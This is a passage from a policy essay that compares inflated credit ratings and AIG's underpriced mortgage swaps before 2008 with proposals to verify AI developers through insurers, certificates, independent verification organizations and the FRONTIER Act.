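In a model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, agencies may also inflate ratings deliberately. They do so when many investors take ratings at face value and when the fees are large compared with the future business they would lose if their reputation were damaged. More competition between agencies can make the problem worse, because sellers can shop for a good rating at more agencies.

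The evidence that banks shopped for favorable ratings is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO layers rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if banks had hidden a harsher opinion from another agency. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Defaults are the better measure, because agencies decide when to downgrade. The same study found that agencies adjusted their results upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. If that is right, banks had little need to shop around, because the agencies were already matching one another.

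### Going beyond the model

The most direct evidence of inflated ratings comes from *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012), which compared the AAA layers that a top agency approved for 916 CDOs with the ones that its own model supported. In their 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of the agency's adjustments made the AAA layer larger, and that on average the adjustments moved an extra 12.1% of the CDO into it. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the largest increases. For the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA layer of 42.6%, and the agency approved 69.4%.

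An analyst can properly adjust a model's result to account for something the model leaves out, such as the skill of the CDO's manager. But Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the manager's experience or by extra protections such as insurance. The CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later, when they should have done no worse than the others if the analysts had been adding good information.

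Griffin and Tang also found in the draft that before April 2007 more than 90% of the AAA layers met only the agency's default standard for AA. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its own standards, the average AAA layer would have received a BBB rating and sold for about 20% less.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of one agency. Only the department that rated new deals had to win business, and it made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored existing deals. CDOs with more favourable initial assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later.

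Inflation on this scale still can't account for all the losses, because the agencies had distorted the results of models that were themselves badly wrong. Investors who had seen an uninflated BBB rating would have paid less, but they would not have been safe. Coval and colleagues follow an index of BBB-rated mortgage securities from early 2007. It traded as high as 98 cents on the dollar and had fallen to about 5 cents by August 2008.

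### Honest error in a rising market

The agencies defended themselves by saying that nobody saw the crash coming. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, the chief executive of Moody's told senators that the AAA securities of 2006 would have had enough protection to withstand the problems in their loans if the economy had not deteriorated in an "unprecedented and unanticipated way". He said that for the first several months, those loans performed much like similar loans during the downturn of 2000 and 2001.

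Subprime lending, meaning loans to people with poor credit records, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Because most of it was recent, the rating agencies had few years of data, and house prices rose in nearly all of them. While prices rise, a borrower who can't keep up the payments can usually sell the house or refinance the loan, so even bad loans seldom default. The agencies had records of many loans that had done well, but could tell little from them about what would happen when prices fell. Some mistakes were plainly accidental. In May 2008 Moody's admitted that a software bug had led it to give AAA grades to billions of dollars of securities.

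But an honest error can also be negligent. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call with Fitch, the third large agency, in March 2007. Fitch's staff said their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. The investor's colleague asked what would happen if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long time. They answered that the models would "break down completely" and the damage might reach the AA or AAA layers.

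An investor found this out by asking a few questions on the telephone. Angelides points out that house prices rose 89% between 2000 and 2006, that a Moody's affiliate warned of an overheated housing market in 2006, and that prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak when Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007. People could have seen the danger by asking what the rating would be if prices stopped rising, without having to predict the worst recession in decades.

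Honest error and inflated ratings also reinforced each other. An analyst who expects house prices to keep rising can approve a larger AAA layer without feeling dishonest, and an agency that profits from large AAA layers has little reason to pay someone to question the forecast. It is hard to explain Griffin and Tang's evidence that most adjustments favored the seller by honest error alone, or the collapse of BBB securities by inflated AAA grades alone.

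### Demand that regulation created

Partnoy's explanation concerns the buyers. Coval and colleagues argue that because banks needed less capital for AAA securities, even a slightly higher yield on AAA mortgage securities than on AAA corporate bonds could have led banks to buy far more of the mortgage securities. A bank that doubted the grade would still get the lower capital requirement. Regulation therefore helps to explain why the market for AAA grades was so large and why doubts about them did so little to shrink it.

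The regulatory licence does less to explain why the grades were wrong. The same rules rewarded AAA corporate bonds, and some of them had existed since the 1930s without a disaster like this one. The licence seems to have done the most damage once banks could make AAA securities from mortgages. The number of very safe companies limited the supply of AAA corporate bonds, but banks could keep making AAA securities for as long as they could find mortgages.

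Investors stopped checking partly for reasons other than the law. In a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Carl Levin said that even sophisticated investors such as pension funds and university endowments had relied on ratings to tell safe investments from risky ones. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that even a holding worth billions of dollars would not have caught his attention if the securities were highly rated. Citigroup had the staff and data to examine those securities, and no rule prevented it.

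Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* recounts that the Commission's majority called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", though four members filed dissenting views. The phrase is about right if it means that the agencies were necessary but did not act alone. Sellers had reasons to seek inflated ratings, the agencies had reasons to grant them, and the models obscured how bad the results could be. Buyers could have stopped the process by assessing the securities independently, but that cost money, and the rules rewarded them for holding highly rated securities.

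### What a later signal would have to share

An AI certificate could turn out to be worthless without resembling a mortgage rating at all. For the comparison to hold, the signal would need most of these features:

1. Readers use one short grade to compare very different products.
2. The seller pays for the judgement and can take its business elsewhere.
3. The seller can adjust the product until it just passes a test whose workings it knows.
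4. The evidence comes from a short, calm period, and failures can arrive together.
5. The grade brings its holder a privilege that does not depend on its accuracy.
6. Readers check less because they have the grade.
7. The judge loses little when it is wrong.

The grade's privilege and the decline in readers' own checking matter most, because they let errors last. If readers had kept examining mortgage securities, more of them would have asked Fitch about falling house prices. If the grade had brought no privilege, sellers would have stopped paying for it once readers stopped trusting it. The other features make errors more likely or more damaging.

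AIUC-1 shares several features with credit ratings before 2008. The vendor pays, chooses the auditor and gets help with fixing its agent before the tests. The badge looks the same on a phone agent and a coding agent, the technology is only a few years old, and agents built on the same model can fail on the same day. A certificate can also gain a privileged role without any law. If a large company buys only certified agents, a vendor benefits from the certificate even if nobody at that company believes in it. But a company can quickly drop such a requirement, whereas regulators kept ratings in their rules for decades and began removing them in earnest only after the 2008 crisis.

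The comparison fits premiums less well because vendors mostly keep them private, so few readers can rely on them, whereas sellers of mortgage securities advertised their ratings. But a premium is a worse guide than a rating was in one respect. Like mortgage securities, insurance policies divide losses into layers, with the deductible at the bottom and everything above the limit at the top. Rating agencies tried to judge the layer that took the last losses, but an insurer has no need to price losses above the limit, where almost all of System B's $2 billion catastrophe fell.

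Defenders of AI insurance dispute that the last feature applies to insurers. Moody's collected its fees when it issued a rating and paid nothing when the security failed, and its share price rose more than sixfold between 2000 and 2007. Insurers do lose money when they misjudge a risk, but AIG and the specialist bond insurers misjudged mortgage securities too, even with their own money at stake.

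## Whether having money at stake keeps insurers accurate

In 2026, whether insurers' own losses would keep them accurate became a central question in a dispute over who should check the largest AI developers. Some policymakers want independent verification organizations (IVOs) to do it, while some critics of that idea would rather rely on insurers.

### Weil's case for insurers

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes the case for insurers in roughly five steps:

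1. Under the current proposals, developers would usually choose and pay the IVOs that judge them.
2. An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and competition makes this worse because developers can shop for the most lenient one.
3. The government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but to spot them it would need the expertise whose absence was the reason for using IVOs.
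4. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk and loses the customer if it overestimates it, so competition pushes insurers towards accuracy.
5. The government should therefore require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers do the checking.

The first two steps repeat the usual criticism of the rating agencies. The fourth explains why insurers should do better. If a developer's expected claims are $10 million a year, an insurer that charges $6 million loses $4 million a year on average, and one that asks for $15 million will probably lose the developer to a rival. An IVO collects its fee even if it passes the same developer too easily.

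Weil argues that the insurer would also keep watching the developer, because the insurer's money is at risk for as long as the policy runs. The government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and enforce ordinary rules on insurers' solvency and conduct. He thinks neither task requires officials to judge which AI models are safe.

### Allen's reply

Gregory Allen responds to Weil in the CSIS paper on AI insurance. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, funded the paper. Allen accepts that sellers shopped for lenient rating agencies, but thinks the IVO laws guard against a repeat. He writes that the agencies were "paid by the issuers they rated and supervised by no one", whereas IVOs would need a public licence. Connecticut's law and a bill in Ohio also bar IVO staff from working for the companies they verify or owning shares in them.

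These rules deal with a different conflict from the one Weil describes. Suppose an IVO has five clients that each pay it $3 million a year. If one of them fails its assessment, the IVO may lose a fifth of its income, even if none of its employees owns shares in that client. Allen doesn't say in this passage who would pay the IVOs. The rating agencies also had more supervision than he suggests, since the SEC decided whose ratings counted under its rules, and in 2006 Congress gave the SEC formal powers over them.

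The threat of losing a licence could still keep IVOs strict if officials can recognise a lenient verification. A simpler fix would be to have someone other than the developer choose the IVO. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new structured securities, but the final law replaced the board with a study.

Allen also points out that an insurer relying on an IVO's work would still risk its own money on the policy. Weil would let insurers hire independent firms to evaluate developers. The same engineers could therefore run the same tests under either plan, and the main difference is whether the developer or the insurer can fire them.

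But the developer would also choose and pay its insurer. Weil's plan avoids the rating agencies' conflict of interest only if the insurer fears claims more than it fears losing the customer.

### AIUC's answer to the comparison with Moody's

AIUC's founders argue that having money at stake will keep the company from lowering its standards. In a November 2025 interview titled *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked how AIUC would avoid the rating agencies' race to the bottom. Rune Kvist replied that Moody's had nothing financial at stake beyond trust, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". His co-founder Rajiv Dattani explained that AIUC would be a managing general agent, and that insurers would pay it according to their profit on the policies. After large losses, it would earn little or nothing, and Kvist added that insurers would stop working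 with it.

Paying AIUC a share of the profit is better than paying it a flat commission, but its pay can't fall below zero. Suppose an agent sells policies for $20 million a year and keeps 15% of any profit. In 19 years out of 20 there are no claims, and the agent earns $3 million. In the other year the insurers pay $500 million in claims and the agent earns nothing. The insurers lose an average of $5 million a year even before they pay the agent, while the agent makes an average of $2.85 million. It might take a long time for anyone to find out that the policies were too cheap.

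AIUC also earns money from certificates. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the companies that build the agents pay AIUC a five- or six-figure yearly fee that does not depend on claims. When a certified company never buys a policy, AIUC is in much the same position as Moody's, because it has a fee to earn and a reputation to protect.

### Underwriters Laboratories and the crash-test institute

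Both sides' favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Weil traces it to 1894, when it began as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers wanted honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Fires were also common enough that insurers could learn fairly quickly if they had trusted an unsafe product.

Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, yet its mark is still widely trusted. This is some evidence against the view that a tester needs an insurer's money behind it. Weil's explanation is that the people who buy a kettle are usually the ones it might electrocute, so they want strict tests and manufacturers have to provide them. He argues that frontier AI is different because much of the harm would fall on people who never chose to use it. The property firm's agent raises the same problem on a smaller scale.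 If it gives a tenant the wrong notice period, the tenant pays the extra rent, so the firm has less reason than a kettle buyer to insist on a strict test.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) fits Weil's argument better. Car insurers founded it in 1959 and still fund it. Among other things, it rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. A pedestrian doesn't choose which car a driver buys, but the driver's insurer may have to pay for the pedestrian's injuries. Insurers therefore have a reason to want that rating to be accurate.

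Trout, Dattani and Kvist say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. This suggests more influence than IIHS could have had, because most of the fall came before it was founded in 1959. But IIHS did develop crash ratings and lobby for airbags, and carmakers could not get a better score by threatening to take their business elsewhere.

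Many insurers backed both UL and IIHS. A single insurer has less reason to fund safety research, because once it has made a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing on research can offer that customer a lower price (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Sharing the cost solves this problem. UL and IIHS also published test results rather than premiums. They are good evidence that insurers will pay for honest tests of products that cause frequent claims, but weaker evidence that one insurer will judge one customer accurately, or that outsiders could learn much from the premium it charges.

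### AIG's mortgage swaps

AIG was the largest insurance company in the United States before 2008. Its Financial Products unit sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller receives a regular fee and compensates the buyer if a bond defaults. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that the unit had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt by the end of 2007. European banks had bought swaps on $379 billion of this debt, mainly to reduce the capital they had to hold, and AIG's reported loss on that group in 2008 was only 0.1%. The worst losses came from swaps on $78 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

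AIG charged very little for this protection. In *The Big Short* (2010), the journalist Michael Lewis puts the price for AAA subprime securities at about 0.12% a year. At that rate, AIG would have earned about $94 million a year on the $78 billion. Ignoring running costs, it would have needed 83 years of those premiums to cover a 10% loss in the CDOs' value. In 2008 alone, AIG reported a loss of $25.7 billion on these swaps, equal to more than 270 years of those premiums.

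The reported losses reflected falling market prices, and AIG's executives insisted that the securities would eventually pay in full. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, called them "money good". McDonald and Paulson found that by October 2014 some of AIG's mortgage investments had permanently lost part of their principal, so panic explains only part of the fall in prices.

AIG had reasons to think the risk was tiny. It insured only the "super-senior" layer of each CDO, which would lose money only after the AAA layer beneath it was wiped out. Cassano later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the loans were diversified and that he had expected no "realised, economic losses", Life Insurance International reports. Another executive, Bob Lewis, told investors in August 2007 that AAA and AA investments would suffer only if house prices fell as far as in a depression. His statement is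 quoted in the *Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which defends AIG's former chief executive Hank Greenberg and blames his successors, but Lewis's reasoning matches Cassano's.

AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, also called the risk in the company's super-senior swaps low in its *Targeted Review of AIG* (2007), citing "portfolio diversification" among other reasons. AIG's exposure through these swaps had grown from $360.9 billion to $467.4 billion in the year to March 2007.

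These reasons depended on the same assumptions as the ratings. If the agencies had underestimated how many mortgages could fail together, the AAA layer gave AIG less protection than it seemed to, so AIG's layer was also riskier. AIG needed to assess the loans itself, but apparently few people there looked closely. According to a passage from Lewis's book quoted in the *Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, the pools of consumer loans that AIG insured went from 2% subprime mortgages to 95%, and its executives approved the deals as if nothing had changed.

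AIG also had too little ready cash. Its shareholders' equity was $95.8 billion, according to Truth on the Market's *The AIG Bailout* (2009), but many of its contracts required it to hand over cash if the insured securities lost value or its own credit rating fell. On September 15, 2008, all three large agencies downgraded AIG. Buyers' cash demands rose to $32 billion, from $23.4 billion three days earlier. The government intervened the next day and eventually made $182.3 billion available.

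### Would insurance regulation have saved AIG?

The best defence of Weil's argument is that AIG did not sell these swaps as regulated insurance, so it could promise to cover losses without holding the reserves required of an insurer. The Commission concluded that AIG had not put up initial collateral, set aside capital reserves or hedged its exposure. It blamed deregulation for preventing state insurance supervisors from stepping in. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that AIG would have had to keep enough capital to back the swaps if the law had treated them as insurance.

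There is a lot of truth in this, but AIG's regulated life insurers also misjudged mortgages. They lent out bonds in return for cash, and an AIG subsidiary invested much of the cash in mortgage securities for them. The insurers lost about $21 billion in 2008, and McDonald and Paulson calculate that eight of the 11 largest would have had negative capital without the rescue. These losses show that insurers under state supervision could take ruinous mortgage risks with their own money. They don't prove that state regulators would have allowed the swaps, because they came from bad investments rather than underpriced policies.

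Ambac and MBIA are a harder case for Weil. Both specialized in guaranteeing bonds. For a premium, they promised investors that a bond would pay on time. They built their business on city and state bonds, which seldom default, and later expanded into mortgage securities. State regulators supervised them as insurers, and both still had AAA ratings in 2007. They also had more to lose from a mistake than most insurers, because investors had little use for a guarantee from a company whose own rating had fallen.

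Both insurers still charged too little for mortgage risk. By September 2008, Moody's was considering downgrading them because of growing losses on subprime debt, according to Insurance Journal. Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Having money at stake gave these insurers a strong reason to be right about mortgages, but not a way to know how many homeowners would default if house prices fell everywhere.

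Having money at stake may still have made AIG more cautious than the rating agencies. In late 2005, AIG's swaps unit decided to stop adding to its real estate exposure, though it completed deals already under way. Moody's continued to rate thousands of mortgage securities AAA. But AIG did not hedge the swaps it had already sold, and its securities-lending business bought real estate investments even faster after 2005.

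### How a price can be too low without hurting the people who set it

AIG's executives seem to have believed that they were charging enough. An insurer can also charge too little when its own staff have doubts.

Having money at stake may not keep insurers accurate, partly because shareholders can lose only what they have put in. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of capital and 1,000 customers, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $5 million claim. If the customers' agents can only fail together, a failure would leave the insurer owing $5 billion with only $1 billion to pay it. Its expected claims are $5 million a year, but its shareholders' expected loss is only $1 million. They can profit on average from a price at which an insurer able to pay every claim would lose money, because the victims bear the losses that the insurer cannot pay. The insurer's capital has the same effect here as the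 policy limit in the premium formula.

A regulator can stop this by making the insurer hold more capital. But to decide how much more, the regulator has to judge whether 1,000 agents could fail on the same day, which requires an understanding of AI. Weil's claim that officials could supervise AI insurers without expertise in AI therefore seems too optimistic. The rules on insurers' capital may be familiar to officials, who might find applying them easier than judging every model's safety. But AIG's supervisor also thought it was doing a familiar job when it called the company's risk low.

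Competition can push prices down further. If a developer's expected claims are $10 million and each insurer is equally likely to estimate $8 million or $12 million, a single quote will average $10 million, ignoring profit and costs. But if the developer takes the lowest of five quotes, it will pay about $8.1 million on average. This is like ratings shopping, except that the insurer with the most optimistic estimate has to pay the claims. If claims are frequent, that insurer will soon learn to charge more. If they come once in 50 years, it may keep winning customers from more accurate rivals for decades.

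Trout thinks established insurers partly avoid this trap because they are wary of risks they can't measure. But he warns that they may underprice a new kind of cover to win market share and collect data on losses faster than their rivals. Outside checks on insurers can even encourage price cutting. The Insurer's *The rating agency paradox* argues that agencies judge an insurer's capital against its premiums rather than the risks it covers. An insurer that cuts its prices by a fifth while covering the same risks can therefore appear to need less capital.

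The people who set prices may also have left before the claims arrive. An executive who underprices a once-in-50-years loss has about a 90% chance of collecting five annual bonuses before it happens. According to Carrier Management, S&P found that growth was still the biggest factor in insurers' executive pay. *The Demise of AIG* reports that the Financial Products unit's share of AIG's operating income rose from 4.2% in 1999 to 17.5% in 2005, which made the unit hard to challenge while the profits lasted. Joseph Cassano, the unit's former head, received $1 million a month as a consultant until September 2008, the month AIG was rescued.

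Asbestos is an older example of the same delay. Workers inhaled it in the 1950s and 1960s, and insurers faced the lawsuits decades later. Trout reports a suggestion that underwriters may deliberately underprice such risks and leave their successors to deal with the consequences. Claims-made policies avoid this problem but are worse for policyholders.

### When Trout expects insurance to reduce harm

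Trout agrees that insurers often fail to make their customers safer. He works for AIUC, though he says it did not fund his research. He starts from the problem that insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay. Insurance therefore reduces harm overall only if the insurer's checks, conditions and prices more than make up for this carelessness.

He expects this to happen under fairly specific conditions. Liability should be clear and strict, so that an insurer cannot save money by helping a customer avoid blame. The policies should be few and large, because insurers give much more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. The insurer should specialise in the risk and preferably be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. It should also be unable to leave the losses from a catastrophe to others.

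The insurer that covers American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what the inspectors find. Studies of pollution insurance also fit Trout's account. Insurance for small, frequent spills seems to have done little good and sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced such disasters.

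Whether compulsory AI insurance would work therefore depends on how legislators write the law. Trout thinks a broad requirement with limits of around $100 million would achieve little. Insurers would compete for many small customers and learn from claims as they came in, and the largest AI companies would use captives, which are insurers they own. A captive puts only its parent company's money at stake, so no outsider would have a new reason to examine the risk.

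He would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance for named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. He would also ban captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover) and require the insurer to have a strong financial rating. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects cover of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, so a $300 million policy might cost $18 million to $30 million. He expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would then have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, or force insurers to share the risk.

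Ambac and MBIA met several of these conditions, since they were specialists with excellent ratings and stood to lose their whole business. Trout's review of past catastrophes suggests why that wasn't enough. He finds that insurers price dangers they know about fairly well, even when the probabilities are uncertain. But dangers they haven't considered can ruin them, as with terrorism before September 11, 2001, and business closures in the COVID-19 pandemic. A nationwide fall in house prices was in between, because many people could imagine one but the models behind the ratings underweighted it.

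Trout would make insurers search regularly for new threats, which should help with dangers nobody has thought of. It would help less with known dangers that most people consider too unlikely to matter. His requirement for a strong rating also has a weakness, because the agencies that misjudged mortgage securities had also given Ambac and MBIA AAA ratings.

### Weil's concession and his remedy

Weil concedes that a premium would be a reliable signal only where the insurer's own capital is at stake. An extreme catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer whatever premium it had charged, so he writes that it would have no more at stake on that risk than a paid auditor. As an example of a loss that no private insurer could cover, he cites the estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

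He still thinks insurance would help indirectly, because many of the precautions that prevent ordinary claims also make a catastrophe less likely. Better security against model theft is a plausible example. But neither an insurer nor a developer trying to lower its premium would have much reason to pay for a precaution that helps only in a catastrophe.

For extreme risks, he therefore wants the law to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and the government to keep its own oversight. Disclosure would tell the public more than a published premium does. A reader of the insurer's full assessment of System B would learn about its 0.1% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss, if the insurer had examined losses above the limit. A law would have to require that examination explicitly, because the insurer doesn't need it to set a price.

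Liability for false assessments is harder to design. A court can decide whether an insurer ran the tests it described, but it can't easily decide whether an estimate of 0.1% was wrong, because a disaster with a true probability of 0.1% will still sometimes happen. Cassano said he believed what he said about AIG's swaps, and a law against deliberate falsehood would not cover someone who was sincerely wrong. A law against careless assessments might, but insurers could then protect themselves by publishing vague assessments or none at all.

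In July 2010, Congress ended the rating agencies' exemption from experts' liability, and the agencies responded by refusing to let sellers include ratings in offering documents. SEC rules required those ratings for many loan-backed securities, so sales were at risk of stopping. Within days, the SEC's staff said they would not enforce the requirement. An AI insurance law would need to make disclosure a condition of selling cover, so that an insurer could not keep selling it while withholding its assessment.

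An insurer bankrupted by a catastrophe can pay neither claims nor damages, so the threat of damages for a false assessment is empty if the falsehood comes to light only then. Regulators would have to check assessments and punish false ones while the insurer still had money to lose, and they would need enough expertise in AI to tell which assessments were false.

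## When regulators rely on private safety judgments

Under Weil's plan, officials would have to tell a sound risk assessment from a false one, and officials with that much expertise in AI could examine many systems themselves. Regulators without that expertise will have to rely to some extent on insurers, auditors or IVOs. They can still catch mistakes in private assessments if they keep some inspectors of their own, but they may learn of a mistake only after an accident if they stop inspecting because the private reports exist.

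### Four degrees of reliance

Suppose a state supervises companies that use AI agents to answer tenants' calls, and some of the agents hold a private certificate. From the weakest reliance to the strongest, the state could:

1. read the certificate as information, alongside complaints and its own tests;
2. inspect companies with certified agents less often;
3. accept the certificate in place of its own inspection;
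4. forbid companies to use an agent without a certificate.

If officials use a certificate only as information, it is useful to a company only while they believe it. When the certificate spares the company an inspection or lets it stay in business, it has some of the value that Partnoy calls a regulatory licence, because the company benefits even if the certifier was wrong.

Inspecting certified companies less often can still be sensible. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 agents earned a certificate and 15 of those were unsafe, while 35 of the 40 uncertified agents were unsafe. Suppose the state can carry out 20 inspections a year. If it picks agents at random, it will find about 10 unsafe ones. If it inspects only uncertified agents, it will find 17 or 18, but it will never find the 15 unsafe certified agents or learn that there are so many. If it uses four inspections on certified agents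 and the rest on uncertified ones, it will still find about 15 unsafe agents a year, and it will gradually learn how often the certifier is wrong.

### Boilers and hospitals

American boiler law goes much further. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and more than 1,100 people died. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. It inspected its customers' boilers and paid if they exploded.

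Many states require regular boiler inspections and accept an inspection by the owner's insurer in place of their own. The insurer's inspector must usually hold a commission from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of the chief inspectors of states and Canadian provinces. The inspector reports to the state, which issues the certificate the owner needs to operate the boiler. State inspectors generally inspect uninsured boilers.

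Boiler inspection is a weaker precedent for letting AI insurers do the checking than it looks, because boilers are much easier to judge than AI systems. The inspector examines the same boiler that the owner will run and compares it with a public engineering code that the state has adopted. An explosion does most of its damage nearby, and the insurer will probably have to pay for at least some of that damage. The state also employs its own boiler inspectors, who can recognise a bad report.

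Hospital safety is harder to judge. Since 1965 Medicare, the American health programme for older people, has treated hospitals as meeting most of its requirements if they are accredited by a private body, now called the Joint Commission. The hospitals pay for the accreditation. Medicare also has state inspectors recheck a sample of accredited hospitals.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 500 of these repeat inspections in 2004. The accreditor had missed serious deficiencies in 123 (78%) of the 157 hospitals where state inspectors found them. Some deficiencies may have appeared between the two visits, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Officials could measure the gap only because they still did some inspections themselves.

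### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that made products such as bomb detectors worried that one failure could bring ruinous lawsuits. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits those lawsuits for products that the Department of Homeland Security has vetted.

The law offers two levels of protection. For a "designated" product, the department sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and that amount is also the most the seller can owe after an act of terrorism. The department can't demand more cover than the seller can buy without unreasonably raising the product's price. To earn the higher level, "certification", the product must also pass a review of whether it works as intended and is safe to use. The seller can then defeat most claims, unless it misled the department.

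CSIS recommends a "federal qualification framework in the style of the SAFETY Act" for AI. The SAFETY Act itself relies little on private safety judgments, because government reviewers examine the product and the insurer only supplies the money. If an AI version gave the same protection to any system that an independent verification organization (IVO) had verified, the IVO would take over the reviewers' job.

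The liability cap would also make the reviewers' job more important. Suppose the government required $50 million of insurance for System B, which has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion loss. Without a cap, B's vendor could lose its whole business. With liability capped at $50 million, the insurer would pay that amount, the vendor would owe nothing more, and the victims would bear the other $1.95 billion. Neither the vendor nor the insurer would then have a financial reason to study losses above $50 million, so the reviewers would have to study them.

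### Who would choose and pay under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal proposal for IVOs. The July text in the U.S. House would require an IVO only for developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs, and each developer would choose one.

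The bill does not say who would pay the IVO, but presumably the developer would, since it must "retain" one. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding sources. The bill is stricter about a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety plan. The developer may pay that auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

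Applying the same rules to IVOs would help, but it wouldn't fully answer Weil's objection, because a developer could pay a fixed fee regardless of the result and still hire a more lenient IVO the next year.

The Under Secretary could prevent this by assigning an IVO to each developer. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, Mandel (2020) opposes a similar idea for ratings. He argues that an agency that gets its work by random assignment has no reason to do better than an average job, and that the government has to decide which agencies are good enough to stay on the list. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would already have to make that decision about IVOs, because they would grant and revoke the licences. The lack of incentive is a more serious problem, though officials could reduce it by giving careful IVOs more work, if they can tell which ones are careful.

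### What officials would see and what they could do

The IVO would report at least every six months and send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold bad news or ask for a softer version first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether the fixes were good enough, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

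If the IVO later decided that a favourable finding was wrong, it would have seven days to say so. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The public would see each report with trade secrets and security details removed, while officials could ask for the full report and the evidence behind it.

Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. They could use this power as Medicare uses its repeat inspections, but a private IVO would still do the work. The check would be better if officials chose a different IVO from the one whose findings they doubted.

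The Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its IVO had approved it. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

Because of these powers, the IVO's judgment would not formally replace the government's. The developer would have to hire an IVO, but the July text does not say it must get a favourable report before releasing a model. Whether officials would contradict an IVO in practice would depend on whether the new office had staff who understood the model well enough to do so.

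The IVO's work is also hard to check because it must decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A boiler inspector can measure the thickness of a steel wall and compare it with a code, but an IVO would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. Two honest, expert IVOs could reach opposite answers because they value the benefits differently, and a developer could choose the one whose values favour approval.

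Fire codes are one example of how to keep such choices public. According to CSIS, private bodies, including one founded by fire insurers in 1896, write model fire and building codes. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would instead propose its own benchmarks and methods, though the Under Secretary would have to approve them and set minimum requirements for assessments.

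An IVO would have little of its own money at stake. The bill would protect it from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. There is a reasonable case for this protection, because one such lawsuit could bankrupt an assessment firm, and few firms would accept that risk. But the SEC gave the rating agencies a similar but weaker protection, and Congress later removed it.

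The IVO could still lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a good reason to put its doubts in writing, but also a reason to recommend so many fixes that it can always point to one the developer ignored.

### Where the bill stands

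The bill has not become law. It reached the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with six sponsors from both parties, and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In August, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But in mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement in Congress was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

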